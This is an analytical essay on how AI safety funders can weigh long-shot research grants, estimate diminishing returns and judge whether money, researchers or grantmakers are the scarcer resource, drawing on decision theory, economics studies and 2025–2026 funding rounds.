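One argument for fanaticism goes in small steps. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99 percent seems better than saving one life for certain. Cutting the probability by another 1 percent seems acceptable too, if the number of lives grows enough. After 1,375 such steps the chance of success is below one in a million, yet each gamble seems better than the one before. To avoid fanaticism, someone has to refuse one of the steps, however large the extra prize, or accept that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a choice between "timid" and "reckless" views.

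Wilkinson thinks a critic could accept refusing a step, so he relies more on other arguments. In one, a donor may be very unsure how much good or bad happened in the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, which nothing they do now can change. For some kinds of uncertainty, adding this unknown amount to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. The donor should then take the long shot. But a donor who rejects fanaticism would choose the safe option after learning the true amount, whatever it turned out to be. That donor must make a choice now that they know they would reverse if they learned more.

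*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) examines this argument. Fanatics face a similar difficulty with a gamble whose prize doubles with every head in a run of coin tosses, so that its expected value is infinite. Any payout is finite, so someone who maximises expected value would always swap their winnings for a fresh try, even for a fee. Yet before the first toss, they can see that paying to swap the gamble for an identical one is a waste.

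In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) recommends the obvious alternative of ignoring very small probabilities. He argues partly that people live only once and can't repeat a long shot until it succeeds. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so long shots can succeed across the whole group.

Ignoring small probabilities also has a technical problem. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each payout is so unlikely that a player who ignored small probabilities would ignore every payout.

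A grantmaker would run into the same problem. The corrigibility programme has about one chance in 50,000 of preventing extinction (2 percent of 0.1 percentage points), so the example funder would reject it with a cut-off of one in 10,000. But if their effects add up, 25 such programmes, costing the whole $500 million, would together have about one chance in 2,000, and the funder would approve them as a bundle despite rejecting each one separately.

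Another option is to cap how much any outcome can count. The cap stops huge payoffs from dominating the decision, but it makes choices depend on scale. A funder might choose a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving 50 for certain, then reverse that choice when both numbers of lives are a million times larger. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism.

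Since every view has drawbacks, the example funder may do best to consider how strong the evidence for each probability is. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues that evidence is usually too coarse to give very unlikely outcomes a definite probability, and that this can justify treating them as zero. No evidence could distinguish a probability of 1 in 10^100 from zero. A 2 percent chance that a theory succeeds is different, because the funder can compare it with how often similar research programmes have worked, and so can fund this programme without being a fanatic. The further 0.1 points of risk is harder to check, and the funder should ask the team to explain it before relying on it.

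### Two kinds of risk aversion

Donors who avoid long shots often say they are risk-averse. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes aversion to a bad world from aversion to having made no difference. The two aversions can lead to opposite choices.

Suppose the example funder has $20 million and counts everyone alive. It can save 4,000 lives for certain through a health charity, at $5,000 each, or fund the corrigibility programme, which has a 1 in 50,000 chance of saving 8 billion. As before, the programme saves 40 times as many lives in expectation if the guesses are right. If the funder dreads a bad world and treats extinction as three times as bad as 8 billion separate deaths, the programme's advantage rises to 120 to 1. If it instead dreads achieving nothing, it might value each outcome at the square root of the number of lives saved.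 The charity's expected value is then 63 and the programme's 1.8, an advantage of 35 to 1 for the charity.

Greaves and colleagues acknowledge that aversion to a bad world doesn't always favour work to prevent extinction. It could count against that work if, for example, humanity might survive into a future worse than extinction.

They are more critical of the aversion to having made no difference, because it can lead donors to choose a worse world. In their example, two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. The donors save four lives in total whether both play safe or both take the risk, but playing safe also does some harm. Yet if each donor wants to be sure of having helped, both will play safe. AI safety funders could make the same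 mistake if two rival theories each needed a backer and exactly one was right.

Defenders have proposed ways to avoid such objections. *Better difference-making views* suggests, among other changes, that donors stop measuring grants against a default of doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues suspect that many donors really want a meaningful life. That motive is understandable in someone choosing a career, but it is a weak reason for a foundation to turn down the grant that does more good.

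### Grants that do harm

A grant can do worse than waste money, because safety research can also speed up AI development. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly as alignment work, and companies then used it to turn language models into products that people would pay for. A theory of corrigibility could have a similar effect if it made agents easier to control and companies therefore released more powerful ones sooner.

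The log scale used for the correction cannot represent a grant that does more harm than good, because every number on it stands for a positive value. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed this out in a comment on GiveWell's post. The funder must therefore estimate the harm separately. Suppose the corrigibility programme has a 2 percent chance of cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 1 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. The chance of harm halves the programme's expected benefit. If that chance is 2 percent, the expected benefit is zero, and at 3 percent the grant has an expected net loss of 3,400 American lives.

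The funder also has to be equally sceptical of the estimated benefit and the estimated harm. If it corrected the benefit down to 42 times the cost but took the harm at face value, a 1-in-4,000 chance of raising the risk by 0.1 points would be enough to cancel the benefit. Almost no research could pass that test, but if the funder corrected only the harm, it would approve almost anything.

In 2016, Karnofsky advised considering a project's worst plausible case as well as its best, and investigating more carefully when the worst case is bad. For the corrigibility programme, the example funder could ask people outside the team which results would help companies build more capable agents and, before the grant starts, agree with the team on how to handle those results.

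## Estimating how fast returns fall as the budget grows

Even if the corrigibility programme is worth $20 million, the example funder still has to decide whether to spend $20 million or $300 million on research of this kind. That depends on how fast returns diminish, since each further dollar tends to achieve less than the one before.

People use "diminishing returns" for three different curves. A laboratory's curve shows what one team produces as its grant grows. The first $2 million might pay for the founders, and the next $2 million for people they were less keen to hire. A field's curve shows what all its teams produce as their total annual funding grows. A problem's curve shows what the next advance costs once researchers have made the easy ones. That cost can rise over decades even if nobody's budget changes.

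Confusing the curves leads to bad decisions. If large laboratories produce less per dollar than small ones, a funder should back more laboratories, but that is no reason to spend less overall. A problem that has become much harder since the 1970s may still deserve another $10 million if solving it is valuable enough.

### The logarithmic rule

A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of spending buys the same gain. Going from $50 million to $100 million achieves as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. In symbols:

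value = k × log(spending)

value of the next dollar = k ÷ spending

So when spending doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford, argued for this rule in a series of posts in 2014, starting from ignorance about how hard a problem is. Suppose a funder can't tell whether a theory of corrigibility would take $10 million or $10 billion to develop. The funder might reasonably treat a cost of $10–100 million, $100 million–$1 billion or $1–10 billion as equally likely. Each tenfold increase in total spending then adds about 33 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 10.

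Under the same assumption, each additional $100 million is less likely to solve the problem than the last. If the first $100 million fails, the next $100 million has a 15 percent chance of solving it. If that fails too, the $100 million after it has a 10 percent chance. A single problem is either solved or not, but a field contains many problems of different difficulty, and adding up their chances gives a fairly smooth curve.

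The rule fails in several situations, including when budgets are very small. The formula makes the first dollar infinitely valuable, whereas real research usually needs a minimum amount to start. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF Filling Critical Ecosystem Gaps* puts that minimum at well over $1 million a year for the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to people working on AI safety and other long-term risks. According to the post, $1 million pays for about 10 person-years of work. Below some such minimum, each extra dollar may achieve more than the last. For example, two theorists who check each other's proofs can achieve more than twice as much as one working alone.

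The formula also lets benefits grow without limit, although a risk can't fall below zero. It works badly when the difficulty is well known. If engineers are confident that a verification tool will cost $30 million, spending $15 million achieves almost nothing, and spending $60 million achieves little more than spending $30 million. And if a safety method needs both a definition of corrigibility and a way to train it into a model, the definition has little value until somebody finds the training method.

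Returns within a year may also fall faster than the rule predicts. A field that needs ten successive steps can't take them all in one year by spending ten times as much, and qualified researchers are scarce.

Suppose speculative research receives $100 million a year (an invented figure), the next dollar is worth 42 times its cost (the corrected mean for the corrigibility programme), and the example funder's bar is 10 times. The field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend in a year before quality falls below that bar, then depends heavily on how fast returns fall.

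| Fall in the next dollar's value when spending doubles | Absorptive capacity | What the funder could add in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 percent | $1,760M | $500M, its whole budget |
| 50 percent (the logarithmic rule) | $420M | $320M |
| 75 percent | $205M | $105M |

A mistake about the curve can matter as much as a mistake about the research. Under the logarithmic rule, cutting the starting value from 42 to 21 lowers the capacity to $210 million, about the same as moving down one row with the value unchanged. Nobody has measured which row describes AI safety, and Jones's model uses an assumed curve, so the best available evidence comes from other sciences.

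### Laboratories

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the funding of Canadian university researchers with four measures of their output over four years: articles published, citations to them, citations to the most cited article, and number of highly cited articles. The researchers came from three disciplines and all had grants from the same federal council. Those with more money did somewhat better, but the relationship was weak, and those with large grants generally had less impact per dollar. Researchers with extra money from the federal health research council were no more productive than the rest. Researchers whose funding increased didn't reliably improve.

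Mongeon and colleagues (2016) found much the same in a larger sample. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* compared the funding of 12,720 researchers in Quebec from 1998 to 2012 with their papers from 2000 to 2013. Returns generally diminished as funding rose, both in the number of papers and in their scientific impact, and the best-funded researchers didn't stand out on either measure.

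Neither study randomly assigned grants. Committees try to give more to stronger researchers, which should make large grants look better than they are, so returns may fall faster than estimated. But some researchers get large grants because their work needs expensive equipment, and they would produce less per dollar at any budget.

The figures for the most cited article are the closest either study comes to measuring rare successes, and they give little support to the idea that large grants lead to major discoveries. But citations may be a poor guide to the value of speculative safety research, because a theory of corrigibility might attract few citations until a developer needed it. The Canadian researchers also had university salaries, whereas an independent safety laboratory often has to spend its first million dollars of grant money on staff and computing power.

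Suppose the example funder can give $8 million to one laboratory or $2 million each to four. If each of the four has an independent 1 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is 3.9 percent. The single laboratory would need a 3.9 percent chance to match that. The Canadian evidence makes that look doubtful, but the comparison holds only if the funder can find four laboratories of the same quality.

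### Fields

Measuring returns to a whole field is harder, because governments put money where the science already looks promising. If a promising field gets more money and then produces more inventions, the money may not be the cause.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) avoided this problem in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), separate institutes pay for research on different diseases, but panels organised by scientific subject score the applications. Funding depends on an application's rank within its panel, so an application can win money because its panel had weaker competition or its institute had more to spend that year. As a result, some combinations of disease and scientific subject receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise.

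The economists traced these windfalls from grants to the resulting articles, then to the company patents that cited those articles. An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology firms.

The NIH patent estimate is good evidence that extra money can still produce results in a field that already receives billions of dollars a year, but it covers only the marginal return at roughly the NIH's existing level of spending. To find how fast returns fall, a funder would need the same estimate at several budgets. Counting patents also gives a major drug the same weight as a useless invention. If one patent in 1,000 supplied most of the value, $10 million would almost always appear to have bought very little. AI safety also lacks an equivalent of the drug industry, whose patents make the benefits of basic research easier to trace.

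### Problems

The best-known evidence on problems getting harder comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020). Jones later modelled spending on AI risk. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of some outcome divided by the effective number of researchers, which it estimates from research spending and the wages of skilled workers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) uses the computer chip as its most famous example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers. The paper also found that research productivity in the US economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

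These results depend on the unit of progress. Twenty doublings multiply the number of transistors by about a million. Even with 18 times as many researchers, each one contributes tens of thousands of times as many transistors to the twentieth doubling as a researcher did to the first. The return per researcher therefore fell when measured in percentage gains but rose when measured in transistors.

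Steady percentage cuts in extinction risk have the opposite effect because, as with the two defences against engineered pathogens, each halving saves half as many expected lives as the one before. The value per advance would therefore fall even if safety research never got harder. AI safety is also younger than chip design, and new kinds of AI system keep creating new problems, some presumably easy. Bloom and colleagues also measured steady streams of improvements, so their rates are a weak guide to the chance of a single decisive theorem.

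### The S-process

A funder can't read its own curve off studies of Canadian grants or computer chips. The Survival and Flourishing Fund instead asks its evaluators to draw one for each applicant they consider. It calls its method the S-process, where the S stands for simulation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the main steps:

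1. Each evaluator draws a marginal value curve for an applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do after the applicant has received a given amount.
2. The evaluators discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much money to entrust to each one's judgment.
4. Software simulates the spending. Each evaluator in turn gives a small amount to the applicant with the highest remaining value, until the money runs out.
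5. The funder makes any final adjustments.

The fund also averages all the evaluators' curves into an extra, simulated evaluator, which limits the influence of any one person's enthusiasm.

Suppose one evaluator has $10 million for two applicants. After applicant A has received x million dollars, the next dollar is worth 10 − x. After applicant B has received y million, the next dollar is worth 6 − y/2. The first $4 million goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's first, which is worth 6. The remaining $6 million is split between them. The value of A's next dollar falls twice as fast as B's, so B receives two dollars for every dollar A receives. A ends up with $6 million and B with $4 million, and the next dollar is worth 4 to either.

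This split produces 62 units of value, or 6.2 per dollar on average, while the marginal return is only 4. Giving everything to A would have produced 50. An equal split would have produced 61.25, so small errors in dividing the money do little harm here. If the funder could get 4.5 units per dollar by saving money for a later round, it should stop after giving A $5.5 million and B $3 million.

The process can also handle several funders. The programmer and grantmaker Oliver Habryka runs a version of it at Lightcone Commons. In Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), two funders back the same project, one up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the funder with the higher limit pays the remaining $50,000.

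The curves are still guesses, and applicants have a reason to influence them. In the fund's 2021 round, evaluators set the value of the first dollar and the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the software drew a straight line between those two points by default. In the example, A's curve reaches zero at $10 million. If A persuaded the evaluator that it could use $20 million, its curve would become 10 − x/2, and its grant would rise from $6 million to $9 million.

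Evaluators may also lack the time to draw good curves. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as an evaluator four times, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after an initial filter. The fund expects about 30 hours of work from each evaluator, or nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz often spends much longer, but still could not keep track of them all. As a funder's budget attracts more applicants, its returns can fall simply because evaluators don't have time to choose well.

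### The 2026 round

The fund's 2026 main round recommended $63.13 million in 115 grants, according to Manifund, compared with an estimate of $14–28 million. That might suggest that good projects were much more plentiful than expected and that returns are barely falling.

But Moskovitz's money accounts for nearly all the growth since 2025. Tallinn was the only funder of the 2025 round, which recommended $34.33 million, and his share in 2026 was almost the same at $34.10 million. That share alone exceeded the top of the estimate, but the fund's estimates are often low. It had expected to give only $10–20 million in 2025, and an earlier round also slightly exceeded its range.

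Most of the excess in 2026 came from the Freedom Track, one of the round's three evaluator panels, which recommended $31.22 million against an estimate of $2–4 million. The Main Track recommended $13.49 million, within the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimate of $10–20 million. So the total probably depended as much on which evaluators the funders trusted as on the quality of the applicants. The curves also didn't fully determine the total, because the company that runs the rounds declined to process some grants that evaluators had recommended.

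Two experienced funders evidently thought the last dollar in the round was worth giving. That sets a rough minimum on how valuable they believed it was, but they could have given the same total if returns fell steeply and their bar for funding was low. The average grant grew from about $390,000 in 2025 to $549,000, perhaps because the process funded each applicant further along its returns curve, or because applicants had grown and needed more.

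After the 2025 round, the fund simulated where more money would have gone. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the biosecurity group SecureBio receives $780,000 of an extra $5 million but only $170,000 of the next $10 million, while METR's allocation rises from $220,000 to $990,000. These allocations help a donor decide whom to fund next, but they don't measure how much less the extra money would achieve. The last dollar might be worth 90 percent of the first or 10 percent. Tallinn's curves for how much to trust each evaluator stopped at the extra $5 million, so the fund had to extrapolate beyond that.

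Comparing different years is also misleading, because the whole curve can shift. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz recalls struggling to find worthy applicants in 2021, but finding plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025. In 2026, Mowshowitz would have been happy to see the same choices funded with "vastly more money". Over those years, both spending and the apparent value of the next dollar rose. A simpler explanation than increasing returns is that the field gained people and organisations worth funding.

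### Lists of marginal grants

The Long-Term Future Fund tried a simpler way to show donors what their next dollar would fund. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) lists invented grants modelled on real applications, grouped by how much the fund might raise over the next six months. Donors could see which kinds of project the fund would support on a small budget and which it would add on a larger one. Later that year the fund published a second list, of hypothetical grants it had narrowly rejected.

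The fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average score was above a threshold. The threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5, but it was 2.9 in 2023, when money was short, so the fund was turning down proposals it would once have supported. How much good was lost is unclear, because a drop in score from 2.9 to 2.5 could mean a 5 percent drop in value or a fivefold one. The managers were also trying to raise money, which gave them a reason to pick appealing examples.

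The lists are now mainly of historical interest. They assumed that applications would keep arriving at a similar rate and quality. According to Manifund, the fund's giving fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, before the fund closed in August 2026.

The example funder could still borrow the idea by asking every applicant what it would do with half, all and twice the amount requested. If the corrigibility team would hire its four best theorists with the first $10 million and spend the next $10 million on a visitor programme, the funder should compare the visitor programme with the first hires of the next team on its list.

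## Finding out whether people or money is scarce

If the corrigibility team wants a visitor programme because it knows of no more theorists good enough to hire, a larger grant would produce little extra theory. Another team might have five good candidates waiting and no money to pay them. Both teams would ask for more money, so the example funder can't tell from their requests which one is short of people.

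### How money turns into higher pay

Salaries make up most of the cost of research. When funders put more money into a field and few new people can do the work, employers bid against each other for the same researchers. Pay goes up and the amount of research barely changes.

How far this happens depends on the elasticity of labour supply, e, which is the percentage growth in the number of researchers when pay rises by one percent. If a field spends its whole budget on salaries, then

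budget = pay × researchers

researchers = constant × pay^e

Combining the two shows that the number of researchers grows in proportion to budget^(e/(1+e)). Doubling the budget therefore multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(e/(1+e)), an increase of 26 percent when e is 0.5 and 59 percent when e is 2. The table shows the effect of doubling the budget from $200 million to $400 million in a field that starts with 1,000 researchers on $200,000 each.

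| Elasticity | Researchers afterwards | Average pay | Cost of each extra researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,260 | $317,000 | $770,000 |
| 1 | 1,414 | $283,000 | $483,000 |
| 2 | 1,587 | $252,000 | $341,000 |

Each extra researcher costs much more than one salary because the higher pay needed to attract them also goes to everyone already in the field. Suppose output is proportional to the number of researchers. If a 1 percent pay rise attracts 0.5 percent more researchers (e = 0.5), higher pay alone cuts the value of the next dollar by 37 percent each time spending doubles. If it attracts 2 percent more (e = 2), the cut is 21 percent. Returns fall further if the new projects are worse than the old ones.

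Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on wages to show that government research spending in the United States raised scientists' pay significantly. The effect was largest in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, mining, civil and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. This makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising in every field.

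Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. So if a funder expects a programme to buy 100 extra years of research, it may get only 67 to 77.

He also argued that government spending crowds out private research. When defence projects raise the pay of electrical engineers, computer makers have to pay more for them too. In AI safety, this effect could be good or bad, depending on where new staff come from. If a nonprofit hires someone who was making models more capable, the AI company's loss may itself reduce the risk. If it hires from another safety nonprofit, the field pays more for the same person. So a funder should ask where its grantees' new staff worked before.

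### Slow supply

A funder can also pay to train more people. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) criticised American policy for subsidising demand for scientists and engineers without checking that universities could supply more of them. But training takes years, and funding may have stopped growing by the time the new researchers are ready.

Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. Universities hired researchers, built laboratories and trained more young scientists. Then the budget levelled off and inflation began to erode it. About 30 percent of applications for research projects succeeded in both 1998 and 2003, but only about 20 percent did in 2006, because the people attracted by the doubling kept applying and earlier multi-year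 grants used up much of each new budget. Money was scarcer for young scientists seeking a first grant in 2006 than in 1998, even though the NIH had far more of it.

AI safety could also end up with more people than it can fund if it trains thousands in expectation of AI wealth that turns out to be small.

Hiring established scientists from other topics is quicker but expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied NIH grants for research on topics the agency had chosen. He found that it takes a substantial amount of money to make a scientist change direction even slightly. But the grants tended to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost. Myers studied moves within medical research. A complexity theorist who moves to alignment may have more to learn, or may find the mathematics familiar and only the application new.

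### Researchers in AI safety

Plenty of people want to work in AI safety. Many research fellowships, which are short mentored training programmes, accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026). Even so, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026.

Many of these programmes also accept fewer people than they have room for. If money were their main problem, they would presumably fill the places they could already afford. Either too few applicants meet the standard, or the programmes are overlooking good ones. Zurek thinks they probably overlook some, since a team that receives thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

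Senior people are much scarcer. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on references from colleagues they trust. Some larger organisations had spare capacity but couldn't hire because of internal headcount limits, rather than a shortage of people or money.

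Suppose 2,000 fellows finish in a year, 80 percent stay in the field, and one senior researcher can supervise four of them. The field would need 400 more supervisors every year. The 80 percent figure comes from MATS alumni from before 2025, and Zurek suspects that other programmes do worse. Some people also take several fellowships, so there are fewer new researchers than fellows. Even if only 1,000 people joined the field each year, it would need 250 more supervisors annually.

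So e is probably high for junior researchers and low for senior ones. A funder that pays for 100 junior posts could fill them quickly but get little research out of them, because nobody would have time to supervise the new researchers.

The shortage of people may be worse in speculative research. The organisations MATS interviewed mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda. Developing a theory of corrigibility takes someone who can work out what the agenda should be. MATS Research found that most technical organisations expected such people to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine work.

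This evidence is weaker than the number of posts about it suggests. MATS chose whom to interview and describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. It also stands to benefit if people conclude that the field needs better training. Zurek, who had been in the field for four months, relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, so the two accounts aren't independent.

### Why rejections don't prove that money is short

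A funder that rejects most applicants seems to need more money. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new initiative run under Manifund, finished distributing $1 million. It funded 33 of 581 applications, or 6 percent, at an average of $30,303. Funding all 581 at that average would have cost $17.6 million.

Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed only 91 applications and screened out 143 early on. If the 33 winners were among the 91, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the average grant size would have cost about $1.8 million. That is a large shortage for a $1 million round, but it is a tenth of what you would estimate from the rejection rate, and the example funder could cover it with 0.4 percent of its budget.

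Even $1.8 million may be too high, because a project that loses in one round can win in another. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, for example, so a single project can add to several funders' rejection counts. On the other hand, the round offered small grants, so we can learn little from it about teams that need $5 million. Some good researchers may also have decided not to apply because the chance of success was so low.

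The Alignment Project's first round shows a similar pattern with larger grants. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is less than 8 percent of all applications but 59 percent of the shortlist. Funding the other 41 at the usual maximum of £1 million each would have cost £41 million, though the reviewers presumably rejected some of them on merit.

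Coefficient Giving's own hiring illustrates why rejections are unreliable evidence of whether people or money is scarce. In May 2026 it extended the deadline for its grantmaker jobs because it had too few applications, but it later told unsuccessful candidates that more than 1,500 people had applied.

### The dispute over grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that the field has money and needs people who can decide where it should go. He estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually stay in an account for another year.

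Hazell (2026), a former colleague, had made the same case two months earlier in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. He estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants, though he said he had low confidence in the estimate and had spent 20 minutes on it. At Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them.

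The writer Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was not convinced. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he thought could each use an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and the journalism centre Tarbell. The fund moves millions to groups like these after a month or two of part-time work. Alexander couldn't see how that process could work well while Coefficient lacked the staff to spend its money.

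Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a funding gap:

- It wants money from funders other than Coefficient, and that money is scarcer.
- It could use more money productively, but not well enough to clear Coefficient's bar.
- It recently became able to spend more, and Coefficient can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting for Coefficient to review it.

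He added that new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications.

His reply is convincing about Coefficient but less so about the field. When an organisation wants independent backers, money is scarce, and the example funder can supply some. When an organisation is waiting for a review, someone who already knows its work could approve a grant quickly. Five grants of $10 million would use a tenth of the example funder's budget and need very little staff time. But they wouldn't buy much speculative research, because the five organisations mostly test models, train people or inform the public.

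Other critics asked why Coefficient didn't hire slightly weaker candidates rather than leave millions of dollars unspent. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time is scarce too. Better evidence for his view comes from Coefficient's technical safety team, which made $140 million in grants in 2025 with three investigators. One of its grantmakers, quoted by the newsletter The Counterfactual, said the team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year with about the same impact per dollar. If that is right, the shortage of staff was holding back good grants. But the team was judging its own work, and most of the results aren't in yet.

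Efforts to find founders have also had some impressive successes. Small grants totalling $143,000 in 2023 funded the launch of the research group Timaeus, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. Manifund thinks a few successes can prove such a programme worthwhile, but as with Coefficient's early bet on Redwood, a donor would also need to know about the failures.

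Larger grants need fewer grantmakers per dollar. In 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million after a six-week process. That is as much as about 5,300 grants of grantmaking.ai's average size. Coefficient also approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after first talking to its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. After these changes, Coefficient still named staff time as the main limit on its impact in September 2026. With grants this large, the limit may soon be the number of people who can run a $160 million organisation.

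### A model of how much the field can use

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate how much money will arrive and how much of it the field can use well. In the base scenario, annual funding jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when shares in OpenAI and Anthropic become easier to sell. The field can make good use of only $920 million of the 2028 funding. Its capacity doesn't catch up until 2033, and by then about $20 billion has been held back or directed elsewhere.

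Chuzeville presents this as a scenario and invites criticism. The starting figures look too low, since the model has $220 million reaching AI safety in 2025, but Coefficient alone committed $351 million that year. The main funders' commitments for 2026, at about $1.85 billion, are already twice the model's $920 million limit on what the field can use well in 2028. These figures don't directly contradict each other, because Chuzeville counts a narrower kind of safety work and some of the 2026 money will pay for later years. Still, $920 million could be the right limit only if funders were wasting a lot of money.

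In the model, capacity grows by an average of about 49 percent a year between 2028 and 2035. At that rate, doubling the 2028 figure to $1.84 billion would bring the catch-up forward by less than two years. Growth of 25 percent a year from the original figure would delay it until about 2037. Growth of 49 percent seems fast if senior supervisors are the constraint, because the field would have to double its supply of them roughly every 21 months. That growth seems much easier if grantees can spend the money on computing power.

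The $6.84 billion is also doubtful. Nearly half of it would come from the OpenAI Foundation, which would have to give $3.17 billion a year to safety, about 13 times Manifund's estimate of its safety giving in 2026. The rest depends on Anthropic's founders, and a difference of one percentage point in their combined stake would change annual safety funding by $326 million.

If a quarter of the expected money arrives and the field can use twice as much as Chuzeville assumes, funding in 2028 would be $1.71 billion and capacity $1.84 billion, so money would be slightly scarcer than people. The model shows what would have to be true for a glut of money to last, but it isn't strong enough evidence for holding money back. Whether to save until capacity grows also depends on when the research is needed.

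### Pay, new organisations and computing power

Higher salaries might attract senior people from AI companies. The Counterfactual suggests matching the $500,000 to $1 million that most senior researchers earn there. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Resolution pays well above nonprofits and universities but won't match the companies' equity.

The cost of hiring people at higher salaries depends on whether existing staff get raises too. If a laboratory with 20 staff earning $250,000 each hires five people at $750,000, the new salaries total $3.75 million a year. If it then has to raise the other 20 to the same level, the five hires cost $13.75 million a year, or $2.75 million each. Paying new staff more than existing staff avoids this, but it may make the existing staff leave.

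AI companies may also lose useful work if safety researchers move elsewhere. Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, thinks this loss is small because alignment researchers in AI companies face diminishing returns. Irving is in a good position to know, but he is also recruiting. MATS Research points out that people can only learn how to turn safety ideas into working products inside the companies.

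New organisations can also use large sums if someone can lead them. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, but admits that a shortage of experienced founders limits how much money the field can use. By recruiting the same people, it may make that shortage worse. It doesn't plan to hire early-career researchers who need much mentoring, so it won't ease the shortage of supervisors for them. Its grant has a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power it needs.

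Computing power is the easiest of these to buy. In *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, OpenAI put its median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). At the median rate, an organisation with 60 researchers would spend $36 million a year. So if AI labour is worth buying, the field could absorb far more money than its headcount suggests.

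### AI labour as a substitute for researchers

OpenAI found that in October 2026 its agents, working unaided, completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

How much time an agent saves at such success rates depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes one hour, and the person redoes every failure.

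- At 79 percent, the task takes an average of 1.6 hours of human time, a saving of 46 percent.
- At 46 percent, it takes 2.6 hours, a saving of 13 percent.
- At 25 percent, it takes 3.25 hours, so the agent wastes time.

If checking took no time, the agent with a 46 percent success rate would also save 46 percent. Mathematics suits AI so well because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a researcher can let agents fail hundreds of times without reading the failures. In 2026 AI disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and it has since solved even harder problems. A theorist who needs a difficult lemma may now get it in an afternoon.

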